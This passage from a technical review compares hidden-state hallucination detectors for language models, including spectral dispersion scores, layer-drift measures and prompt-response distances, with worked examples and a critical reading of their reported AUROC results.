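q(i) = λ(i) / [λ(1) + … + λ(m)]

matrix entropy = −[q(1) log q(1) + … + q(m) log q(m)]

The entropy of the spectrum is 0 when a single direction accounts for the whole spectrum and log m when the spectrum is flat across all m directions. Earlier work used this entropy to study the information content of hidden states, and Yeats and colleagues tried it as a hallucination score.

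*D-Score*, published in July 2026, counts the singular values that are at least 1/τ of the largest one, where τ is a tolerance the user chooses. Mathematicians call this count a relative numerical rank. A high count again indicates hallucination.

The table compares two invented responses of two tokens each. Response A has the hidden states (4, 0) and (−4, 0.1), and response B has (1, 0) and (0, 1). The last column shows B with its vectors ten times as long.

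| | A | B | B, lengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the centre | 4.0 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Gram determinant | 0.16 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Hidden score | −0.92 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| D-Score with τ = 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The tokens of A are far apart but lie almost on one line, so they enclose very little area. The tokens of B are close together but point in different directions. B has lower dispersion than A (0.71 against 4.0) but a larger volume (1 against 0.16), so a rule that flags low dispersion and a rule that flags large volume both flag B. Hallucinated tokens could therefore crowd together, as Ding and colleagues claim, and also fill a larger volume, as Sriramanan and colleagues claim.

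The two rules can also disagree, as they do with the lengthened version. Its dispersion is now higher than A's, so the first rule flags A, while the second still flags B. Matrix entropy and the D-Score stay the same, because multiplying every vector by the same number doesn't change the ratios between eigenvalues.

So the findings don't necessarily conflict, but none of these studies computed both kinds of score on the same responses. The studies also differ in what they measured. Ding and colleagues scored only the response tokens of newly generated answers, whereas Sriramanan and colleagues measured the prompt and response together, on existing passages. A reader can't assume that "dispersion" means the same thing in two papers without checking the formulas.

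The explanations are harder to reconcile than the measurements, though each fits the polarity of its own score. Ding and colleagues argue that a faithful response keeps adding new meaning and so spreads out. *D-Score* proposes that a faithful text stays organised around one coherent interpretation, while a false claim adds traces of doubt or counter-evidence that take up further directions.

### Results on single responses

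The hidden score and the D-Score have both been tested on FAVA-Annotation and RAGTruth, two collections of texts in which people marked the hallucinated passages. FAVA-Annotation contains model-written answers to general requests. RAGTruth includes summaries of news articles, in which a claim counts as hallucinated if the article does not support it. Both studies run the finished texts through an open model by forced scoring and report the result from the best layer. The AUROC values below come from *D-Score*.

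| Texts | Model | Hidden score | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA-Annotation | Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 |
| FAVA-Annotation | Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 |
| FAVA-Annotation | Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Llama-2-7B | 0.541 | 0.573 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Llama-3-8B | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| RAGTruth summaries | Vicuna-7B | 0.519 | 0.602 |

These signals are weak. With 167 hallucinated and 167 other texts in the FAVA test, an AUROC of 0.58 has a standard error of about 0.03. Choosing the best of 32 layers on the same labels may also have raised the figures. At a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of the non-hallucinated texts, the D-Score detects 13% to 18% of the hallucinated ones.

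The D-Score is ahead in all six rows, which is better evidence than any single difference. But it has two settings, the layer and the tolerance τ, while the hidden score has only the layer. A map of results for Llama-3-8B on FAVA shows similar AUROC values across a broad region of layers and tolerances, so a single lucky setting is unlikely to explain the lead. The map does not show whether settings chosen on one dataset would work on another.

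The published tables leave some doubt about how either score compares with simple output uncertainty. In *LLM-Check*, perplexity has an AUROC of 53.22% with both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the AUROCs of both entropy scores also match across the two models to the second decimal. Two different models are unlikely to produce three such matches, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error. *D-Score* repeats these figures as baselines.

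The type of error makes more difference than the choice of model. With Llama-2-7B, Sriramanan and colleagues report these AUROC values for the hidden score on FAVA:

- 0.805 for invented content
- 0.679 for wrong entities, such as a wrong name or place
- 0.633 for unverifiable statements
- 0.587 for wrong relations between entities
- 0.563 for subjective statements

All but one of the results are higher than the overall 0.584. The entity test alone has 187 texts in each class, more than the 167 in the main test, so the tests cannot all use the same comparison texts.

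On another part of FAVA, where a language model had edited errors into truthful texts, the hidden score fell to 0.514. An entropy score based on the most uncertain stretch of text reached 0.770 on the same examples. Each hallucinated text here is mostly identical to its truthful counterpart. One example changes *The Ballad of Big Al* to *The Song of Big Al* and the Discovery Channel to the National Geographic Channel. A few false words in a long text may change the average over all tokens too little to notice. The hidden score may also reflect the general character of texts that contain inventions rather than the false statements themselves.

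The signal is also no stronger when a model reads its own writing. Llama-2-7B's hidden score reached 0.541 on the model's own summaries and averaged 0.572 on those of four other models. This is some evidence against the idea that the score reflects something about the state a model is in when it hallucinates.

*D-Score* explains more specifically what the score should detect. It separates the hidden states into a coherent part and a conflict part, and proves that the count rises by at least q if the conflict part has q sufficiently strong directions orthogonal to the coherent part. The proof is short and correct, but it assumes that the conflict part exists, which is what needs to be shown. The paper reports no experiment that tests for these directions.

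*D-Score* tests indirectly whether the score detects conflict with what the model knows. If it does, it should work better on errors that the model can recognise. The researchers asked each model whether each text was a hallucination and kept only the hallucinated texts that it identified correctly. The AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.639 to 0.655 for Vicuna-7B, but stayed at 0.63 for Llama-2-7B. *D-Score* treats the Llama-3-8B result as proof that many of the detector's errors occur because the model doesn't recognise the false claim.

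The result is too uncertain to support that conclusion. The Llama-3-8B subset has only 118 texts, fewer than the 167 non-hallucinated texts in the full set, so the researchers must have removed some non-hallucinated texts too, presumably to keep the classes equal. With 59 texts in each class, the standard error is close to 0.05, about as large as the improvement. The hidden score also improved on this subset, from 0.571 to 0.622, although its formula does not count conflict directions.

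### Where the spectral scores disagree

The hidden score, matrix entropy and the D-Score all increase when a fixed number of token vectors of equal length point in more varied directions, but they can rank real texts in opposite orders. Yeats and colleagues started from templated correct answers, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and changed one property at a time. The table gives the AUROC over all three of their subject areas, using the best layer in each case.

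| Change to the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number, largest error | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Added "probably" or "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Answers a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Matrix entropy detects repeated answers perfectly, while the hidden score ranks them in almost exactly the wrong order, even at its best layer. The hidden score works fairly well on truncated answers, but matrix entropy tends to rank them in the wrong order.

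The formulas provide a possible explanation. When an answer repeats itself, the later tokens lie close to combinations of the earlier ones, so each contributes a very small distance and the average logarithm falls. Truncation removes later tokens, which tend to be more predictable, so the average may rise. Matrix entropy isn't divided by m, and its maximum, log m, grows with the number of tokens, so it tends to be high for answers that go on too long and low for answers that stop too soon. Yeats and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and repetition and truncation change an answer's length as well as its quality.

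The three scores also differ in how much they change with massive activations, the few enormous values in some tokens' hidden states. Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose hidden states are all at right angles to one another, each with a squared length of 330. All eigenvalues are 330, the matrix entropy is log 100 ≈ 4.6, and the hidden score is log 330 ≈ 5.8. If one token instead has a coordinate of 2,622, the largest value found in LLaMA2-7B, its eigenvalue becomes about 6.9 million. That token accounts for 99.5% of the total, and the matrix entropy drops from 4.6 to 0.05 although the other 99 tokens are unchanged. The hidden score rises only from 5.8 to 5.9, because the logarithm compresses the large value and the average divides it by 100.

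How much a single large activation affects the D-Score depends on τ. The largest singular value is now 2,622, and the other 99 are √330 ≈ 18. With τ = 100, the cut-off is 26 and the score is 1. With τ = 150, the cut-off is 17 and the score is 100. Real spectra fall off gradually, so the jump would be smaller, but the cut-off would still depend on the size of a single activation. *D-Score* describes the score as independent of scale, which is true only when all vectors grow by the same factor.

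This matters in practice because the score covers the whole input text, including the first token, where LLaMA2-7B has its massive activations. Leaving out that token would remove the outlier, but subtracting the average vector would not. *D-Score* suggests centred and normalised matrices as future work and warns that long or varied texts can raise the count without any hallucination.

### Spread between sampled answers

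EigenScore uses nearly the same formula as the hidden score on a different object. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, asked a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. From each answer they took one vector, the hidden state of its last token at the middle layer. The matrix then has one row and column per answer, not per token:

EigenScore = (1/K) × log det(Σ + αI)

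Here K is the number of answers, Σ is the table of dot products between their vectors after a small adjustment, I is the identity matrix, and α = 0.001 keeps the determinant above zero. A high score indicates hallucination. The reasoning is that a model will give an answer in similar form each time if it has learned it, but will give different answers if it is guessing.

If all ten vectors are identical and have length 1, Σ has one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 0. The score is [log 10 + 9 × log 0.001] / 10 ≈ −6.0. If the ten vectors are instead at right angles, every eigenvalue is 1 and the score is about 0. The calculation does not use the spread of tokens within each answer. Ten answers could each have tightly clustered tokens and still differ from one another, so a high EigenScore is not evidence for or against low dispersion within a response.

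Chen and colleagues call Σ a covariance matrix, which normally means subtracting the average of the ten answers. Their formula instead subtracts from each answer's vector the average of its own coordinates, so whatever the answers have in common remains. The difference is small here, since the usual method would give −6.9 instead of −6.0 for identical answers. It would matter for the hidden score, because subtracting the average token vector from all token vectors makes the determinant exactly zero, and its logarithm is then undefined unless one adds a constant such as α.

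Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B on four question-answering datasets. They counted an answer as correct if it resembled the reference closely enough, either in wording or in the similarity of sentence embeddings. These are the AUROC values for LLaMA-7B with the embedding-based labels:

| Dataset | Perplexity | Similarity of wording | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
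| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

The column for similarity of wording shows results from comparing only the text of the same ten answers. Using the hidden states improves on these results by about 0.06 on the two datasets with longer answers. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, the hidden states give no improvement, and perplexity, which needs only a single answer, does slightly better.

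These figures also depend on how answers are labelled. On CoQA, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.764 when Chen and colleagues counted answers as correct if their word-overlap score was above 0.3, and 0.835 when they required 0.7. Labelling differences between papers can therefore shift the AUROC by more than EigenScore's lead over a text comparison.

Comparing answers cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. To reduce this overconfidence, Chen and colleagues cap the top and bottom 0.2% of values in each coordinate of the penultimate layer while the model generates its answers. This raised EigenScore's performance on CoQA from 0.793 to 0.804, so capping helps only a little, if at all.

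On FAVA-Annotation, Sriramanan and colleagues obtained 0.590 for the *INSIDE* method, about the same as for their own hidden score. The test is harsh on *INSIDE*, because the sampled answers came from GPT-3 and the *INSIDE* score describes the whole set of samples, not the text that people had annotated. *INSIDE* was also much slower, taking more than a minute per text on their hardware, compared with 2.7 seconds for the hidden score for all 32 layers.

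### Spectral features in trained classifiers

Two further methods let a classifier learn whether high or low values indicate hallucination. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) tracks the spectrum as the model generates text. At each step it takes the hidden states of the last N tokens at several early layers, joins each token's vectors end to end, and computes the singular values of the resulting matrix. Each squared singular value divided by N gives an eigenvalue. It computes 22 features from these, including the leading eigenvalues, the ratios between neighbouring ones, the entropy of their shares of the total, and their distance from the Marchenko–Pastur law, the distribution of eigenvalues that uncorrelated noise would produce. A small recurrent network takes the sequence of features and predicts whether the model is hallucinating.

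With the best type of recurrent network, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across seven models. On LLaMa-7B it was 0.894, compared with 0.810 for *INSIDE*. Combinations of three features scored between 0.698 and 0.789 on that model, so reaching 0.894 depends on combining many features.

These numbers are hard to interpret because the two classes used different kinds of question. For the factual class, the model answered the question that belonged to a passage from HaluEval. For the hallucinated class, it answered a random question that another model had supplied for the passage. A third model judged the answers. A classifier could do well by detecting that the question doesn't fit the passage, a mismatch that exists before the model generates anything. Accuracy started near chance and rose over the first few generated tokens, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because those tokens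 also depend on the mismatched prompt.

Ettori and colleagues describe the hallucinated spectra in a way that sounds impossible. Hallucinations, they write, "concentrate variance in a few dominant directions", and yet their spectra are "flatter and more dispersed". The features do allow both observations, because the leading eigenvalues are raw numbers and the entropy uses shares. Suppose a factual sequence has the eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, and a hallucinated one has 10, 6 and 4:

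| | Factual | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 8 | 10 |
| Its share of the total | 80% | 50% |
| Median eigenvalue | 1 | 6 |
| Entropy of the shares | 0.64 | 1.03 |

The hallucinated sequence has the larger leading eigenvalue and the flatter spectrum. It also has the higher median eigenvalue, as Ettori and colleagues report for their data. But "concentrate" is the wrong word here, because the total variance is larger and the leading direction has a smaller share of it. The leading share and the entropy can both be higher if one direction dominates and the rest of the variance is spread thinly over many others, but higher sums of raw eigenvalues are not evidence of that.

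A second inconsistency has no such solution. Ettori and colleagues report that hallucinated sequences have higher entropy and lie closer to the noise law than factual ones. But when they explain why the method works, they say that normal text follows the noise law and that hallucination departs from it with "larger leading eigenvalues, reduced entropy, and widened gaps". They cite the same plot for both claims. This doesn't affect the AUROC values, because the network learned from labelled examples which direction indicates hallucination. Still, *EigenTrack* is poor evidence that hallucination makes the hidden-state spectrum either flatter or steeper.

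The other trained method measures yet another kind of spread. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, take one token at a time and ask how much its hidden state varies over the layers. Their method, SIVR (Sequential Internal Variance Representation), computes three numbers for each token t:

v(t) = log det(Σ(t) + αI), where Σ(t) is the covariance of the token's hidden states over all layers

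c(t) = 1 − ‖average over the layers of h(l, t) / ‖h(l, t)‖‖

e(t) = entropy of the model's output probabilities at that token

The first measures the volume that the token's vectors occupy as they pass through the model. The second, called circular variance, measures only how much their directions differ. It is 0 if they all point the same way and approaches 1 as they cancel out. For the three directions (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.67, 0.33), which has length 0.75, so the circular variance is 0.25.

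This "dispersion" compares layers rather than tokens, so it is closer to drift than to dispersion as D2HScore defines it. But drift depends on the order of the layers, whereas shuffling them would leave v(t) and c(t) unchanged.

Srey and colleagues feed the three numbers for every token, along with ten summary coordinates of the hidden states, into a small transformer trained to recognise wrong answers. They keep the whole sequence because an average can hide a local change. In the sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the volume settles after the first tokens and then jumps at "Portugal", which is wrong because Praia is in Cape Verde.

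SIVR avoids a fixed polarity because a score's polarity can reverse between models. On SciQ, a set of science questions, this happened to the training-free score CoE-R, which reached 0.654 with Llama-3.2-3B but 0.323 with Llama-3.1-8B. Over all the paper's datasets and three main models, SIVR averaged 0.795, compared with 0.764 for the best competing method, a trained probe that uses attention weights and token probabilities.

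How much of this comes from the spread over layers? Srey and colleagues removed parts of the input with Ministral-8B and obtained these average AUROC values:

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Volume and circular variance | 0.713 |
| The same with output entropy | 0.763 |
| Hidden states alone | 0.755 |
| Full SIVR | 0.781 |

The two measures of spread help detect hallucinations, but on their own they do worse than the hidden states. Adding output entropy, which doesn't require hidden states, gives a gain of 0.05.

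The compact features transferred better between datasets. A classifier on the full hidden states fell to an average of 0.494, no better than guessing, while the three numbers per token gave 0.606. Full SIVR gave 0.587, so the summary coordinates that helped on familiar data lowered the score on new data. Because output entropy is one of the three numbers, the comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.606 is due to the spectrum.

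## Other measures of change called drift

In D2HScore, low drift indicates hallucination, whereas other papers report that high drift does. Much of this disagreement arises because the papers measure drift between different things, such as a prompt and its response, or the same question with and without added text. But some scores disagree even though they all compare layers.

### Distance and angle between layers

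Chain-of-Embedding is the source of CoE-R and CoE-C, two of the scores that Ding and colleagues used as baselines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, follow the average hidden state of the response tokens, h(l), from the input embeddings h(0) to the last layer h(L). They measure how far it moves and how much it turns at each step, and divide both by the values for the whole path:

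distance term = average of ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(L) − h(0)‖ over all steps

angle term = average of angle(h(l), h(l+1)) / angle(h(0), h(L)) over all steps

CoE-R = distance term − angle term

A low CoE-R indicates a wrong answer. In Qwen2-7B, wrong answers had a smaller distance term and a larger angle term than correct ones, so in the same layers they showed less drift by distance but more drift by angle.

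An invented example with two steps shows how this can happen. Both paths start at (1, 0) and end at (0, 1), but they pass through different middle points:

| | Through (3, 3) | Through (0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance per step | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Distance term | 2.55 | 0.81 |
| Average angle per step | 45° | 90° |
| Angle term | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| CoE-R | 2.05 | −0.19 |

The second path stays close to the origin, where a short move can turn the vector through a large angle. Wang and colleagues found that the intermediate states of wrong answers lay closer to the origin than those of correct answers.

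They explain the longer route of correct answers by comparing it to slow, deliberate human thinking. Massive activations could also produce a longer route. In models where these activations occur at response tokens, they would move the average away from both its start and its end in the middle layers.

CoE-C, a second version of the score, is meant to be more robust to extreme values. It represents each step as an arrow whose length is the unscaled distance and whose direction is the angle, then takes the length of the average arrow. Wang and colleagues say that CoE-C moves in the same direction as CoE-R, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Adding 30° to every angle rotates the average arrow without changing its length, so CoE-C penalises variation in the angles rather than their size. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, the AUROC for CoE-C is within 0.024 of the AUROC for distance alone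 in three of the four models.

The main experiments cover seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and label answers by exact match. These are the average AUROC values, with the best of ten baselines in each domain:

| Domain | CoE-R | CoE-C | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.661 |
| Reasoning | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.552 |
| Knowledge | 0.637 | 0.639 | 0.561 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.593 |

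The lead over the baselines is consistent, but the signal is moderate outside mathematics. For Qwen2-7B, CoE-R reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on the knowledge test and 0.72 on reading comprehension. Wang and colleagues say that the distributions of correct and incorrect answers "do not overlap" in this model, but if that were so, the AUROC could be close to 1.

### Similarity to the final layer

Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, compare each layer with the last one instead of the next one. For each token they compute the cosine similarity s(l) between its hidden state at layer l and its final hidden state. They then look for a turning point τ, the layer from the tenth onwards where the curve of s(l) bends most sharply, and compute two numbers:

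stability = 1 − variance of s(1), …, s(τ)

convergence = average increase in s per layer after τ

Their score weights the two equally and combines the tokens using one head's attention weights. A high score indicates confidence. In their plots, uncertain answers fluctuate for longer in the early layers and approach their final state more slowly, so too much early change is a warning sign by this measure.

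The convergence formula is simpler than it looks. The increases after τ add up to s(L) − s(τ), and s(L) is always 1, so

convergence = [1 − s(τ)] / (L − τ)

The score is the same whether the path after τ is smooth or hesitant. With ten layers left, a token that has reached a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.01, and one at only 0.3 scores 0.07. The formula therefore gives a higher score to a large late change, although Bu and colleagues describe early convergence as a sign of confidence.

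The score still worked in tests on 1,000 examples per dataset. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it beat the best baseline by between 0.006 (on CoQA) and 0.033 (on SQuAD). On GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.654 for a method that samples several answers.

### Shifts across several layers

*HalluShift* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) compares layers that are a fixed number apart. It computes two measures for each pair of layers and averages each over the tokens. The first is the cosine similarity between the two layers' vectors. The second is the Wasserstein distance between the vectors after softmax has turned each into positive numbers that sum to 1. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. *HalluShift* does this separately for the hidden states and the attention vectors.

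In HalluShift, a small neural network combines these measures with features of the output probabilities, such as the lowest probability of any chosen token. The network learns from labelled answers how to interpret them, so the method doesn't assume in advance whether high or low values indicate hallucination. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a much simpler version without training, so their near-chance result doesn't show how well the original works.

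On HaluEval, HalluShift classified 88% of dialogue responses correctly, compared with 66% for an earlier classifier that used only token probabilities. On question answering, the earlier classifier did better, at 95% to HalluShift's 92%, and on summaries the two scored 98% and 99%. Token probabilities alone were enough for two of the three tasks. Because HalluShift also uses token probabilities, its lead on dialogue doesn't show how much the change between layers contributed.

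### From prompt to response

Some detectors measure how far a response is from its prompt. Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev (2025), in *Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, study questions that come with a supporting text. They found that hallucinated answers lie closer to the prompt than other answers do, the opposite of what they expected.

Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of vectors through a similarity function, or kernel. They apply it to the outputs of individual attention heads:

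MMD² = average similarity within the prompt + average similarity within the response − 2 × average similarity between them

If these averages are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, MMD² is 0.3. If the response tokens move closer together, raising their average similarity from 0.6 to 0.8, MMD² rises to 0.5 even though their similarity to the prompt hasn't changed. Low dispersion within a response would therefore increase this distance, other things being equal. Hallucinated responses can have both low dispersion and a low MMD only if something else offsets this increase, such as greater similarity to the prompt.

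Oblovatny and colleagues suggest that hallucination reflects "lazy" computation, in which the model superficially rephrases the prompt. Their own check gives this little support, because hallucinated and correct responses repeated the wording of the prompt to a similar degree.

The polarity also depends on how they choose the heads. They rank the heads by how well a small distance indicates hallucination on labelled data, and keep at most six. This procedure favours heads that fit the finding and discards any that point the other way. A second version of the paper shows how much the choice matters. It selects heads using pairs of sentences labelled for whether one follows from the other, without any hallucination labels. These are the AUROC values on SQuAD for two collections of such pairs:

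| Model | Heads chosen on SNLI | Heads chosen on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Both columns use the same score and test data, but changing the heads reverses the ranking. When hallucination labels were used to select the heads, the method reached 0.93 for Mistral-7B on SQuAD but only 0.60 on news summaries. The main results also list 0.93 for XSum, another summarization set, but that whole column seems to be copied from the SQuAD results. In the ablation tests, the XSum result is 0.59.

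*Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Yugay et al., 2025) treats tokens as points joined by attention weights and measures how separate the response is from the prompt. In this work, hallucinated answers have weaker connections to the prompt. This needn't contradict the MMD finding, because an answer can be close to its prompt in content while its tokens attend to the prompt less.

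### From one context to another

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, use "drift" for the effect of adding text to a prompt. They took questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and added up to 15 snippets written by GPT-4o. One series of snippets was relevant but contained some subtle errors, and the other was irrelevant or misleading. After t snippets they computed

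context drift = 1 − cosine(h(t), h(0))

Here h(t) is the last token's hidden state in the final layer, and h(0) is its value without any snippets. Both states come from the same layer, so this drift doesn't measure change within a single pass through the model.

Wei and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and report that drift and hallucination grow together and then level off, but their figures don't support this as a general rule. With irrelevant snippets, the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.94 after the first snippet to 1.00 after the fifteenth, while its context drift fell from 0.286 to 0.273. For Falcon3-7B, the rate rose from 0.92 to 1.00 and the drift fell from 0.361 to 0.343. Both rose in Llama3.2-1B.

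The hallucination rates are doubtful. All the listed rates are multiples of 0.02, which suggests a sample of 50 questions, although TruthfulQA has 817. With 50 questions, a rate of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04. After nine relevant snippets, the similarity between answer and reference is exactly 0.8228 for five different models, which is unlikely if the scores come from the models' own answers. The scoring program may have received text that began with the added snippets and cut it off before the answer. If so, the hallucination rate would partly reflect errors in the snippets.

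The paper also describes a "locking" threshold, beyond which hallucinations supposedly resist correction. The model reaches it when the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attention weights with and without snippets settles at about 0.69, and their rank correlation approaches zero. But this divergence can't exceed 0.693 (ln 2) when computed with natural logarithms, and it is already at about 97% of that maximum after a single snippet.

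These attention measures probably reflect the length of the added text. To compare prompts of different lengths, Wei and colleagues pad the shorter list of weights with near-zero values. After three relevant snippets, the rank correlation is −0.0368 in both Qwen2.5 models, −0.0371 in both Falcon3 models and −0.0390 in both Llama models. Models of different sizes would be unlikely to redistribute their attention in ways that produce the same correlation. The values probably match because models in the same family split a prompt into the same number of tokens.

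### Low drift and high drift

Korun (2026) uses "center-drift" for failures in which the output moves towards the middle of the embedding space. In an experiment on GPT-2 with 15 prompts per group, this type separated reliably from the others in at most three of 20 repetitions.

The table lists what the main methods compare and which result they treat as a sign of hallucination or uncertainty.

| Method | Comparison | Warning sign |
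|---|---|---|
| D2HScore | Key tokens in neighbouring layers, by distance | Low drift |
| Wang and colleagues, distance term | All response tokens in neighbouring layers, by relative distance | Low drift |
| Wang and colleagues, angle term | All response tokens in neighbouring layers, by relative angle | High drift |
| Bu and colleagues | Each layer with the last, by cosine | High early variation, slow late change |
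| Dasgupta and colleagues | Layers a fixed number apart | Learned from labels |
| Oblovatny and colleagues | Prompt and response, by head outputs | Small distance |
| Bazarova and colleagues | Prompt and response, by attention | Large separation |
| Wei and colleagues | The same question with and without added text | High drift |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from these different comparisons. Misleading text can move the final hidden state far from where it would be without that text, while the resulting answer stays close to its prompt. Neither distance determines how much the answer's hidden states change from layer to layer.

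### Conflicts that remain between layer scores

Scores that compare layers give conflicting results partly because their methods differ in three ways. One is whether they measure distance or angle, which can give opposite results for the same path.

The two measures also differ in scaling. Chain-of-Embedding divides the length of each step by the distance between the start and end points, while D2HScore uses the raw step length. Suppose one response moves 10 units in each of two steps along a straight line, and another moves 5 units in each step but ends only 2 units from its start. The first has more raw drift per step (10 against 5), but the second has the larger scaled distance (2.5 against 0.5).

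The scores also emphasise different layers. Bu and colleagues look for fluctuations before the turning point, whereas layers with long vectors dominate D2HScore. A wrong answer could fluctuate a lot in the early layers and move little in the later ones, and both scores would flag it. Neither study computed the other's score, so this is untested.

None of these differences explains why the same formula reverses between models. In mathematics, CoE-R scored 0.384 for Qwen1.5-7B and 0.758 for Qwen2-7B. Srey and colleagues found a similar reversal between two Llama models on science questions. The distance term alone scored 0.749 for Qwen1.5-7B, which suggests that the angle term caused the failure there. Ding and colleagues' score has no angle term and kept its polarity in all their tests, but they tested only five models of similar size.

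### Direction of the change

A single number for the amount of change may not reflect its direction. Suppose a hidden state moves 2 units in one layer and another 2 units in the next. It ends up 4 units from its start if both moves go the same way, or back at its start if the second move undoes the first. The average distance per layer is 2 in both cases. A move towards the right answer also counts the same as an equally long move towards a wrong one.

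Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, look for such reversals. Their method, DeLask, applies the model's output layer to the hidden state after every layer, which gives a provisional probability p(l) for every possible next token. It then compares each change in these probabilities with the previous one:

Δ(l) = p(l) − p(l−1)

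driftance = cosine(Δ(l), Δ(l−1))

A driftance value near −1 means that the layer reverses the previous update. If driftance falls below a chosen threshold, DeLask blends the layer's hidden state with that of the layer before it. DeLask does this to prevent errors during generation, so it uses driftance to assess individual layers rather than responses.

The evidence for this reading is that accuracy tends to rise when the researchers skip layers with negative driftance, except for the last layer. But a reversal can be a correction. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is", and its probability for Sydney goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.4, with the remaining probability on Canberra. The driftance is −1, so DeLask would weaken the layer that moved the model towards the right answer.

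The gains are small. For LLaMA3-8B, accuracy on the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA rose from 39.7% to 41.7%, a gain of about 17 of 817 questions, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 54.9% to 55.4%. The researchers chose the threshold by hand and found the best setting, −0.15, on TruthfulQA itself. Other thresholds gave accuracies between 39.9% and 40.9%.

DeLask is designed to weaken a layer more when its driftance is more negative, but at the best setting the effect is tiny. The current layer's weight in the blend is σ(0.01 × driftance), where σ is the logistic function, so any driftance between −1 and −0.15 gives a weight between 0.497 and 0.500. In practice, DeLask averages every flagged layer almost equally with the one before it.

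In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) detect hallucinated responses by using the direction of each update to a token's hidden state. They check whether the update points towards the tokens that the token attends to. To do this, they project the update onto the hidden states of the tokens in the text, apply softmax, and compare the result with the attention weights for the 20 most-attended tokens. They interpret a close match as a sign that attention drove the update, and a poor match as a sign that the feed-forward block did, by adding knowledge stored in the model.

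The ICR score depends on the size of the update as well as its direction. Projections of 2 and 1 become 0.73 and 0.27 after softmax. If the update is twice as long, the projections are 4 and 2, which become 0.88 and 0.12.

A single layer's score reached an AUROC of 0.769 on HaluEval with Qwen2.5-7B. A small classifier that uses the scores from all layers did better, and beat the other tested detectors in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. For Gemma-2, Zhang and colleagues also replaced the attention weights with equal weights, which leaves only the pattern of the projections:

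| Input | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projections only | 0.799 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.772 |
| Projections and attention | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |

Most of the signal therefore comes from how the update relates to the other tokens. A classifier that uses only the length of each update would show directly how much the direction adds, but the experiment doesn't include one.

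### Unstable and stable errors

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Dunning-Kruger Effect*, distinguish "confused" hallucinations, in which the model's internal states are unstable, from "stubborn" ones, in which they settle too early. A detector that flags only instability would miss the stubborn hallucinations and might rate them as safer than correct answers.

If both types exist, whether high or low drift indicates an error could depend on the mix of errors. Suppose a detector treats high drift as a sign of error and has an AUROC of 0.90 on confused errors but 0.30 on stubborn ones. If 70% of the errors are confused, its overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.72. If only 30% are, it drops to 0.48. Confused errors would fit the early fluctuations that Bu and colleagues describe, and stubborn errors would fit the low drift in D2HScore. Neither study sorted its errors this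 way, so the match is speculative.

Mao, Yu and colleagues propose GHOST, a detector that focuses on confused hallucinations and uses early convergence as a complementary signal. It passes geometric features of the hidden states and the output probabilities to a nonlinear classifier, which, unlike a score with a single threshold, can learn to treat both very high and very low change as suspect. In tests on four datasets, including RAGTruth and HaluEval, GHOST beat other detectors that use internal signals. It was competitive with methods that use only a model's outputs, and needed less than a tenth of the computation.

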